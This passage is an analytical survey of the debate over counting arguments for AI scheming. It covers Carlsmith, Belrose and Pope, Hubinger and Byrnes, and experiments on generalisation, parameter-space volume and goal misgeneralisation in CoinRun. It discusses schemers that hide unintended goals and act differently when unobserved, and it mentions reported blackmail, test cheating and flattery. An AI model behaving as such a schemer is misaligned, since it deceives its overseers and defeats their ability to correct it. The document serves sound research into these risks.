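Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered Carlsmith's argument in February 2024 with one that has the same form but a false conclusion. A network *overfits* if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, it has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything with them. Many more functions therefore overfit than generalise, so by this argument we should expect training to produce a network that overfits. People once expected this of networks with more parameters than examples. A 2006 textbook illustrates the worry with a set of points. Infinitely many complicated curves pass through all of them, and almost all of those curves are useless for predicting the next point.

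Belrose and Pope apply the argument to a network that other researchers had trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one of these sums to every pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 10^430,100,828. The researchers trained the network on 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions get all of these right. Belrose and Pope couldn't compute the share of these functions that also get more than half of the other problems right with standard software, but it can be calculated using logarithms and is about 1 in 10^185,000,000. Yet networks trained on this task generalise to new problems.

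The 992 correct answers supply about 14,000 bits. If every function that fits them were equally likely, a further 614 million bits would be needed for an even chance of getting more than half of the other problems right. Fitting the training data can't supply those bits, so they must come from the inductive bias, which is the way networks represent functions and the way gradient descent finds them. Experimenters have deliberately built networks that fit their examples and fail on new ones, so the success of training can't be explained by a lack of bad networks to find.

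The parallel does not refute the general argument in steps 1 to 4, because it is an example of a very strong filter, not of hitting a small target without one. But it does refute the inference that a trained network will have a property because most functions that fit the data have it. Belrose and Pope make the same objection to the hazy version, because there also seem to be many ways to overfit.

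### What overfitting tells us about scheming

In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith replied that a reasonable argument can still have a false conclusion. He imagines a man, Bob, who ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, we should give substantial probability to Bob having eaten at a Chinese restaurant. We then learn that he spent an afternoon playing golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting the options would have misled us about how he spent that afternoon, but Carlsmith doesn't think this tells us much about where he ate.

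If Bob was equally likely to have chosen any of the restaurants, there is a 91 per cent chance that he ate Chinese food. But counting is more reasonable here than it is for AI goals, because restaurants need customers. A city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants probably has many people who like Chinese food, and Bob may be one of them. The number of possible goals for an AI system has no similar connection with the goals that gradient descent tends to produce.

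Carlsmith also asks critics for an alternative. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it seems sensible to start by giving any particular resident a low probability of guilt, even though the murderer wasn't picked at random. A critic who rejects all such reasoning has to explain why it works in this case.

Networks' success on new examples would matter more if it showed that gradient descent disfavours schemers. Carlsmith says that to show this, critics need to name a property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. Behaving the same way on new examples as in training isn't enough, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Simplicity may not be enough either, because a schemer can have a very simple goal.

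Belrose and Pope suggest two properties of neural networks that would work against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it spots a subtle sign that nobody is watching. They also say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make the long chains of reasoning needed for scheming hard to carry out. This second property is less reassuring for systems that write out many steps of reasoning before they act. Carlsmith said he would happily focus less on counting if direct evidence about inductive bias pointed away from schemers.

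### Whether a system's goals come first

Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference because of paradoxes like those of the chords and cubes. They then consider a defence that uses Huemer's restricted version, which applies the principle only to whatever comes first in the order of explanation. If a system had a "goal slot", a separate component whose contents direct all its abilities, its goal would explain its behaviour, so we could spread our probabilities evenly over goals but not over behaviours. This would rule out the argument about overfitting but not the one about scheming.

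Belrose and Pope answer that a trained system has many habits triggered by different situations, and that its "goal" is a summary of those habits rather than their source. They add that a network with a separate slot for its goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its present task but might serve some other goal.

Belrose and Pope use the example of a frog that snaps at flies. In its pond, small black dots are nearly always flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether the frog aims at flies or at dots, since both aims produce the same snaps. Belrose and Pope reply that it doesn't need to, because evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They say training has the same task, which is easier than determining exactly what a system aims at.

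This works as long as the situations stay the same. If somebody scattered black pellets over the pond, it would matter a great deal whether the frog snapped at them, but a past in which the dots were flies wouldn't have determined whether it did. One commenter pointed to birth rates, which have fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea. Evolution produced people whose desires led them to have children in earlier conditions, but the same desires often don't now.

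Another commenter noted that we could describe a chess program by listing what it does in each position, or say much more briefly that it tries to win. The shorter description also helps predict its moves in positions nobody has seen. So a goal can summarise a system's behaviour and still be a good guide to what it will do next. Belrose later clarified that she and Pope wanted to block the use of Huemer's rule to rescue the counting argument, and hadn't meant to deny that some AI systems are well described as having goals.

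They also doubt that a goal-like component would make a whole system scheme. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given enough plans, the planner would find one that exploits the second program's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It wouldn't plot to blackmail the managers. The example is a good reason to doubt that search alone leads to scheming, but the planner still misses the hospital's target.

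### The estimate of 0.1 per cent

Belrose and Pope conclude that we should assign a probability of perhaps 0.1 per cent or less to scheming emerging spontaneously. Refuting the counting argument removes a reason to expect scheming, but it can't justify such a low figure. Someone who starts at even odds needs about ten bits of evidence against scheming to reach 0.1 per cent. In the essay, only the remarks about inductive bias could supply that evidence, and Belrose and Pope describe them as very brief.

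In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, agreed that both of Carlsmith's counting arguments are weak. But he thought it too early to be so confident about future systems. He found it more plausible that developers would accidentally reward schemers over honest systems. Such rewards would act as a filter that selects for schemers, and its strength wouldn't depend on the number of possible goals.

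Alex Turner, an AI researcher, reached a narrower conclusion in a memo inspired by a draft of the essay. He considered the training methods of the time, in which a network learns to predict text and is then lightly adjusted with human feedback. He argued that counting provides almost no evidence that scaling up these methods would produce schemers. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act independently, and said he worried about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects. His memo therefore offers little reassurance about systems trained to pursue goals over long tasks.

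### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had used counting arguments himself, replied that Belrose and Pope were wrong to give every function equal weight. Many programs, or settings of a network's parameters, can produce the same function, so counting those instead gives more weight to functions that can be produced in more ways.

He illustrated this with points that lie on a straight line. A vast number of programs memorise the points, since such a program can do anything elsewhere. There are also a vast number of programs for the line, even though there seems to be only one way to learn it, because we can add any comments or unused code to the shortest program.

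Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long. A rule for the line takes 100 bits, and a list of the known points takes 600. After the list, the remaining bits determine the program's output everywhere else:

| | Learning the line | Memorising the points |
|---|---|---|
| Bits required | 100 | 600 |
| Bits left free | 900 | 400 |
| Different functions | 1 | 2^400 |
| Programs | 2^900 | 2^400 |

More functions memorise the examples than follow the line, but programs that produce the line outnumber programs that memorise by a factor of 2^500. If we choose every bit of a program by tossing a fair coin, we should expect the line. When we count programs, the argument therefore predicts success on new examples.

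One of the essay's authors replied that giving shorter programs exponentially more weight is a substantial assumption rather than indifference, and that a theory about programs needn't apply to neural networks. Hubinger answered that the weights follow from treating each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both points are correct. Hubinger's calculation is sound, but it starts from a particular measure, and someone still has to show that gradient descent resembles that measure.

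The correction also makes the conclusion about goals much less obvious. In an earlier talk, Hubinger had said there was essentially one way for a system to want exactly what its developers want, but a huge number of ways for it to want something else and behave well out of prudence. A critic pointed out that this can't be a count of parameter settings, since many settings produce the same behaviour. Hubinger said he had been explaining the argument at a high level. Turner agreed that counting settings is more appropriate than counting functions, but said nobody understands the settings well enough to estimate what share of them would produce a scheming system. Making that estimate would probably require a real advance in the theory of how networks generalise. So Hubinger's version survives the parallel with overfitting, but it can't yet tell us how likely scheming is.

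### Whether counting and simplicity are the same argument

In a later comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing one argument. The list of goals that begins with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". Equally, a program that leaves its goal unspecified, and so uses whatever happens to be in the computer's memory as its goal, is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness.

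Suppose a system stores its goal in 30 bits, and helpfulness requires particular values for 20 of them. Then only 2^10 of the 2^30 possible settings make the system helpful, or about one in a million. Equivalently, helpfulness has a 20-bit disadvantage, because specifying it takes 20 bits that a random goal doesn't need.

Byrnes's most important claim is that training can't remove this disadvantage if the system can scheme. Whatever such a system wants, the best way to get it is to give the right answers during training, so every goal is compatible with the training data. A rule that picks the simplest goal consistent with the data would then pick the simplest possible goal, and Byrnes sees no reason to expect that goal to be good for people.

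Deception requires planning, and a system that keeps track of both the truth and a cover story must compute more. Byrnes accepts that the extra computing counts against scheming, though perhaps negligibly. On planning, he replies that the argument concerns powerful systems, which we already assume can plan and deceive. He also concedes that counting provides negligible evidence of danger if other reasons rule out scheming as a real possibility, and he wasn't sure that this was a good way to think about the best language models of the time.

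The 20-bit figure also assumes that a system's goal is settled as if at random once the system can deceive. Carlsmith notes that arguments from counting and simplicity both leave out the path training takes. If a system acquired its goal while it was still too weak to scheme, many unintended goals would have shown up as mistakes, and training could have removed them. Later training would then create little pressure to replace an intended goal that was already earning high reward. But an unintended goal that survived this period might also persist, because the system could by then protect it.

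### Whether the argument rules out too much

Byrnes was answering a reader who thought the parallel with overfitting was important and didn't understand what a corrected counting argument would look like. Another commenter told that reader to weight goals by their complexity, or by the best available model of which goals training favours.

Does the number of possible goals still matter once some have more weight than others? Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6. The tosses provide about 29 bits of evidence for 0.6 over a fair coin, however many other values we could have guessed.

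The commenter answered that on every reasonable measure, most goals would still differ from human values. The commenter later added that the unwanted ways of generalising vastly outweigh the wanted ones when weighted by any reasonable model of what networks learn. The reader then asked why this argument doesn't rule out everything that deep learning does well. The reader said that image recognition and speech synthesis systems work, even though there are many ways to perform well in their training too, and that language models trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages. The reader said the argument isn't very convincing if it "proves too much" by counting against deep learning in general.

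The reader is right that the existence of many ways to perform well in training isn't enough reason to expect failure. But these successes didn't come from inductive bias alone. As other commenters on the essay pointed out, researchers spent years finding techniques that prevent overfitting, and developers who see a network generalise badly can collect more varied data and try again. They can do this because the mistakes are obvious, as when an image classifier calls a dog a cat. In the coin example, too, the experimenter can distinguish a bias of 0.6 from other values by tossing the coin, but no number of tosses would let her distinguish two coins that behave identically until she leaves the room.

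### The dispute since 2025

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, criticise the 2025 book for naming no evidence that could count against its theory. They imagine a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could explain this, including poisoning everyone, and most of them may not be generous. But nobody concludes that the coworker is probably a poisoner, because there is no evidence of it.

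The example shows that counting motives is a poor guide when we know how common each one is. We have met many people who share food, and hardly any were poisoners, but we have no such record for powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that friendly talk from a chatbot is weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it until it talked that way. If systems with good goals and systems with bad goals would both have learned to sound friendly, we can't tell from the friendliness which kind we have.

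Barnett and colleagues make a stronger point about the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change a brain only through genes, which hold far less information than the brain and none of what the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, so Barnett and colleagues compare it to human learning. A child who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This is a reason to expect training to be a much stronger and more predictable filter than evolution was. But the adjustments still respond only to what the developers measure, so however fine they are, they don't push the network from one setting to another if both earn the same reward.

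Barnett and colleagues also discuss the book's list of worrying behaviour, which includes blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and flattery. They say that these are human failings, and so don't support the claim that AI systems have alien drives. A reader of their essay replied that human preferences aren't necessarily safe either, since a person who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster.

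Carlsmith questioned the size of the target in a talk in December 2025. He worked at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself. He finds it plausible that trained systems will have strange motives, though their training on human writing gives them human concepts to build on. But he denies that disaster follows. The older version of the argument depended on the assumption that an AI system would end up ruling the world, so that any error in its values would be fatal. Carlsmith thinks developers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions safely, and that many systems with imperfect values could do this. Similarly, an image classifier may mistake a specially altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still be reliable on the pictures it is normally given.

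If Carlsmith is right, the baseline probability of an acceptable system is higher and training needs to supply fewer bits, but he doesn't claim to know how many. The first system capable of causing a catastrophe must behave well as soon as it has the chance to cause one, and a schemer would deliberately mislead anyone trying to predict what it would do. He also accepts that a system searching hard for unusual plans might find ways around its restrictions.

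A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* raised a further objection in May 2026. The commenter said we would have to add a lot of "ad-hoc and very specific information" to the probabilities of different networks to make friendly systems likely. Training data is very specific information, but it isn't ad hoc, because developers choose it before they see how the system turns out. Whether it is the right information depends on which possible systems would behave differently on it.

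### Whether training separates the intended goal from its rivals

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a trained system has the intended goal rather than a particular rival equal the odds set by the inductive bias, multiplied by how many times more likely the intended goal is than the rival to produce the rewarded behaviour. Belrose and Pope expect the inductive bias to disfavour schemers, while Byrnes expects the starting odds to be heavily against the intended goal. If both goals would produce exactly the same behaviour throughout training, the second factor is 1, and more training of the same kind doesn't change the odds.

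Small differences in behaviour can add up over many episodes. Suppose a schemer reveals itself in one episode in 10,000, and training eliminates any system that does. Over 100,000 independent episodes, the schemer has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving, which gives the intended goal an advantage of 14.4 bits. That would remove most of the 20-bit disadvantage in the goal-slot example.

The 14.4 bits can also count against the intended goal. If the people who score the answers prefer a comforting falsehood in one episode in 10,000, an honest system earns less reward in those episodes than a rival that says whatever scores well. Training can select the intended goal only if it includes situations where that goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour, and the developers can tell which behaviour to reward.

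## What experiments show about training as a filter

Researchers usually test a trained network on new cases from the same source as its training examples, such as more photographs of house numbers. Networks tend to do very well on these tests, which measure how well they generalise to similar cases. But the tests can't show which of two goals a network has if both lead to the same behaviour on those cases. A few experimenters have therefore built tests in which the two goals lead to different actions, and these have often shown that training produced the wrong goal.

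### Networks that fit the data and fail on new cases

Ordinary training has to avoid an enormous number of networks that fit the examples and fail elsewhere. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, showed how close these networks lie by building some. They trained a network to label its training examples correctly and, at the same time, to label a second set of examples wrongly. Both sets came from the same source. A network with enough parameters can do both, and it then fits the training examples but fails on new ones:

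| Task | New cases right after ordinary training | New cases right after "poisoned" training |
|---|---|---|
| Points of two colours arranged in a spiral | 98.5% | below 53% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Photographs of house numbers | 97.1% | 28.2% |

In the spiral experiment, poisoned training started from points along the path that ordinary training had taken, and it found a bad network near every one. Ordinary training therefore passes close to bad networks the whole way without settling on them, which is direct evidence that training acts as a filter.

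In their explanation, each network is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. A good network's parameters can change a fair amount before it starts to make mistakes on its training examples, while a small change is enough for a bad one. Huang and colleagues measured the size of these safe regions, or *basins*, by moving away from a network in 3,000 random directions until its training error passed a cut-off. For the house numbers, the basins around good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones, a difference of about 33,000 bits.

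A modest difference in width can produce such a figure, because volume depends on the width in every dimension. In a network with 270,000 parameters, a basin 10 per cent wider in every direction has a volume about 11,000 orders of magnitude larger.

The comparison leaves out the number of basins. If bad basins outnumbered good ones by more than 10,000 orders of magnitude, they could still fill most of the space. This is conceivable, given how many functions fit the addition problems in Belrose and Pope's example. So even if a single good basin is far larger than a single bad one, that doesn't mean a random point will probably land in a good one.

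*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) repeats the comparison with a simpler kind of poisoning, adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data. Extra examples amounting to about 3 per cent of the original data were enough to make the basins noticeably smaller. The exceptions were some networks trained on small colour photographs with little poisoning, where the measurements were less reliable.

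Huang and colleagues also trained a neural network and a much simpler linear model to sort small photographs into classes. Both had between five and six times as many parameters as training images and fitted every training image, but the neural network classified 92 per cent of new images correctly and the linear model only 49 per cent. They also trained another neural network with 13 different methods, two of which did not use gradients, and it beat the linear model by a wide margin every time. This suggests that much of the filter lies in the structure of neural networks and less in the method used to train them.

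The filter can also favour wrong answers. In one task, a circle separates two groups of coloured dots. Networks found the circle when the experimenters left a wide gap between the groups, but drew odd shapes around individual dots when they narrowed it. The circle still separated the dots perfectly, but it ran so close to them that a small change in the parameters would cause mistakes. Training favours boundaries that stay well away from the examples, which helps only when the true boundary does too.

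### Finding networks by guessing

If good networks fill most of the space of networks that fit the data, picking parameters at random until a network fits the data should find good networks too. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Their "guess and check" method picks every parameter at random and keeps the network only if it labels all the training images correctly. Otherwise, the method discards it and picks all the parameters again at random. They found that the networks they kept did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent.

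The method works only with very little data. With two classes, a random labelling gets all 16 images right once in 65,536 tries, and each extra image doubles the number of tries. *Loss landscape is all you need*, a set of slides about the work, describes tasks with between 2 and 32 training images and a network with more than 10,000 parameters. This network is flexible enough to label every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly.

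Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in Chiang and colleagues' comparison of gradient descent with guessing. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from unusually large random parameters. These make a network's outputs so extreme that its measured error drops almost to zero once every label is right, and training nearly stops. Guessing isn't affected, because multiplying a layer's parameters by a constant doesn't change the labels the network predicts.

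Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | New images right, on average |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent from large random parameters | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent from standard starting parameters | 96.3% |

We can convert these percentages into bits by giving equal weight to every way of labelling 1,000 new images. Picking out the labellings that are at least 83 per cent right takes about 347 bits, and the 16 training images supply only about 16. The structure of the network must supply most of the rest, since nothing else about guess and check favours good networks. Picking out those that are at least 96.3 per cent right takes about 775 bits. By this measure, gradient descent adds more than the structure does, so it is hard to argue that the training method matters little.

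Gradient descent's contribution also depends on the shape of the network. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network improved the results of gradient descent but barely affected guessing. Adding layers made both methods worse, which suggests that the network's structure was the cause. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, in a simpler kind of network, guessing gets worse with width and better with depth. The effect of depth evidently varies with the task and the model, and neither result covers training on millions of examples.

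### Two to the hundredth power labellings

Other researchers have approximated random sampling to study it with more data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell odd digits from even ones. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent.) They then recorded how each network labelled the same 100 test images. There are 2^100 ways to label those images, or about 10^30, and a large enough network could produce any of them while fitting all the training images.

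Researchers trained a network a million times from different random starting parameters. They then estimated how often each labelling would appear if they drew parameters at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training images. Finding such networks by random draws was not feasible, so they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers.

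The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of both the training results and the random draws. Trained networks averaged 1.88 errors per 100 test images, and the random draws averaged 1.61. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement on film reviews and photographs of clothes, and with several variants of gradient descent.

Their figures give a lower bound on the filter's strength. Trained networks averaged 1.88 errors, whereas the average would be about 50 if every labelling were equally likely. At least 53 per cent of the trained networks must have made three errors or fewer, because otherwise their average would have been higher. Only about one labelling in 10^25 has so few errors, so the filter strength is at least 81 bits.

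The random draws also have a filter strength of at least 81 bits, so the training images and the network's structure can account for nearly all of this filter. This seems to conflict with Peleg and Hein's finding of a large gap between training and guessing. Peleg and Hein trained their networks on only 16 examples. They also object that an approximation based on infinitely wide networks doesn't apply to practical ones. Mingard and colleagues accept that the training method has smaller effects, which depend on its settings. Both groups agree that the network's structure supplies a strong filter, but they disagree about how much gradient descent adds.

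### The chance of drawing a language model

Nora Belrose, who co-wrote the essay against counting arguments, later helped estimate the probability of getting a trained network by drawing parameters at random from the distribution that training starts from (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*). The network was Pythia 31M, a small language model with roughly 31 million parameters. The estimate also counted near copies, which had to lie in the region around the model and give almost the same probabilities for the next piece of text.

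Their answer is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which is 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 bits per parameter. They compare it to picking a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

This number's size alone doesn't show that training is a strong filter. Scherlis and Belrose defined the target as a region around the model that training had produced, and an equally small region around some useless network might be just as improbable, like the code 4816. A target chosen independently of the trained model, such as "predicts text well", must be larger, since many parameter settings behave exactly like Pythia without being near it. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs.

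The estimate is also rough. To measure a region's volume, Scherlis and Belrose move away from the model in random directions and record how far they can go before its behaviour changes. The region extends much further in a few directions than in the rest, and those few contribute most of the volume, but a random sample nearly always misses them. The simplest version of the method therefore usually gives an answer millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling the long directions more often, but say it is still unclear how close their estimate is to the true volume.

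The estimate is rough, but nobody could find Pythia by drawing parameters at random. Gradient descent can reach such models because it gets feedback at every step, as the thief does when the lock's dials click.

Scherlis and Belrose also measured a poisoned image network produced by Huang and colleagues' method. For much of training, the region around it was larger than the region around an ordinary network. It became smaller only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to do much worse on new images, and it was still smaller at the end of training. These results fit the *volume hypothesis*, the idea that training generalises well mainly because simple functions take up more of the parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version, in which only volume and fit to the data affect which network training produces.

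### A counting argument that predicts success

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider a learner that picks at random from all the large networks that fit the data, without preferring simple ones. They prove that this learner still does well on new examples if a much smaller network could explain the data.

The proof is a counting argument. A large network can contain a small one in many ways, and most of the large network's remaining parameters are then free to vary. The large networks that contain the small one therefore take up far more of the parameter space than those that fit the examples but fail elsewhere. Hubinger's argument about programs had the same form, with unused bits in place of free parameters. Madhow and Wang prove the result for networks whose parameters can take any value within a range.

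Suppose the small network has width *w* and depth *d*, the large one has width *W* and depth *D*, and there are *n* training examples. With high probability, the share of new cases on which the random network is wrong is at most about

*wdWD*/*n*,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. If the small network is 10 units wide and 3 layers deep, and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep, then *wdWD* is 300,000. With 30 million examples, the bound is about 1 per cent. Doubling the width of the large network doubles the bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

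The result also covers data in which somebody has altered *m* of the labels, with a bound of about *W*(*wD* + *m*)*d*/*n*. A few altered labels barely weaken the bound, but in the same example, altering 1 per cent of them would push it above 1, where it rules out nothing. The random network might still do well, because bounds of this kind can be far too pessimistic.

The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. If two small networks fit the same data, one using the intended rule and the other a rival rule, we can expect a random network to be right on most similar cases, but the theorem doesn't predict what it will do where the two rules disagree. The experiments with poisoned networks, guessing and random sampling have the same limitation, since all their test images came from the same source as the training images.

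### The coin at the end of the level

An experimenter has to change the situation to find out which of two rules an agent has learned. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent would earn the same reward whether it had learned to go to the coin or just to run right.

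When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles competently, so it hadn't lost its skill. They found the same pattern in other games:

| In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| The coin was always at the right-hand end | The coin could be anywhere | Generally ran to the right-hand end |
| Cheese was always in the top right corner of a maze | The cheese could be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
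| A yellow line was the goal | A yellow gem and a red line were present | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| There were twice as many locked chests as keys, and only opening chests earned a reward | There were twice as many keys as chests | Often collected every key before opening the remaining chests |

Langosco and colleagues also define what it means for an agent to have the wrong goal. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable the path would be if it were following a rule with no aim. If the agent earns little of the intended reward but its path is more probable under the first assumption, they call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The comparison is a likelihood ratio averaged over many possible rewards and rules, so someone has to choose how to weight them. The difficulty of choosing a measure therefore applies even to identifying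 an existing agent's goal.

A success rate can also be misleading without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), experimenters trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in other places. It got the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels, but that doesn't show it had partly learned to seek coins, because a coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The agent beat the baseline by only 3.63 per cent, or less than a tenth of a bit, and the experimenters thought its skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

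### How much training data it takes to separate two goals

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it in the test, and more random placement helped further. If an agent that always runs right hits half of the moved coins by accident, it loses only 1 per cent of its reward when the coin is moved in 2 per cent of levels. A loss of about that size is evidently enough to change what agents learn in training.

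In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread across only the rightmost 20 per cent of each level could find coins anywhere in the test. Although the training levels had no coins on the left, they were enough to teach this because they separated "get the coin" from "go to the end".

The agents' behavior was harder to correct in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents improved, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese. Two per cent is not a general rule. The amount of data needed depends on how easily the network can learn each goal and how much reward it loses by pursuing the wrong one.

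Ordinary test scores can hide the problem completely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates levels where the intended goal and a rival goal require different behavior from levels where the same behavior serves both. In two games about a mouse and cheese, agents did well on the levels where the same behavior serves both goals, under every training method and mixture of levels tested. On the other levels, some of these agents earned little of the intended reward but were still capable enough to pursue the rival goal, which the experimenters had never used as a reward.

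### What these agents tell us about counting goals

The coin and maze experiments support one part of the counting argument, that doing well in training isn't enough to single out the intended goal. The experimenters rewarded exactly what they wanted, and the agents did well in training but still learned something else.

The experiments give much less support to the idea that a system's goal is like a random draw from all the goals that fit the training data. Many strange goals would have fitted, such as getting coins on levels like those in training and avoiding them on all others. Langosco and colleagues instead found simple rival goals closely connected with the reward, such as a direction, a corner or a colour, and these results held across several random starts. The researchers expect agents to learn rivals that are easier to detect than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback,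 and neither this tendency nor the results can be predicted from the number of possible goals.

The yellow gem experiment shows the filter's direction most clearly. In training, the goal was both yellow and a line, so the reward did not favour following colour over shape, and neither choice in the test was a mistake by its standard. The agent's preference for the gem must have come from its inductive bias. The 89 per cent figure, from 102 choices in the test, measures how consistently an agent followed colour, not how likely training is to produce an agent that prefers colour.

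These agents were small networks playing simple games. None was scheming, and their goals became clear as soon as somebody moved the coin. They are better evidence for the book's claim that training can produce unintended goals than for Carlsmith's concern about systems that hide them. The experiments also show how developers can correct an unintended goal that isn't hidden, provided they think of the right alternative explanation for the agent's behavior. Even after seeing an agent run to the right, Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to check that it had learned to move right and not to reach the wall beside the coin.

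### Measuring networks that behave alike

When two networks behave the same way on every available example, an experimenter can still compare their parameters. Scherlis and Belrose measured the volumes around their poisoned and ordinary image networks using only training images on which both behaved alike. The poisoned network still had the smaller volume, so its parameters contained evidence of a fault that its behaviour on those images didn't reveal.

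Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates can eventually help detect scheming, but the image networks test that idea only indirectly. The poisoned network was more complex than the ordinary one because it had to learn an additional task, getting particular images wrong. A network with an unintended goal might instead be simpler than one with the intended goal. Running right seems simpler than recognising a coin and going to it, and Byrnes expects many of a schemer's possible goals to be simpler than helpfulness. The network with the unintended goal could then have the larger volume.

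An experimenter could test this in CoinRun by training one agent that runs right and another that seeks the coin, then measuring the volume around each using only levels with the coin at the right-hand end. If the agent that runs right had the larger volume, choosing the agent by volume would select the wrong one.
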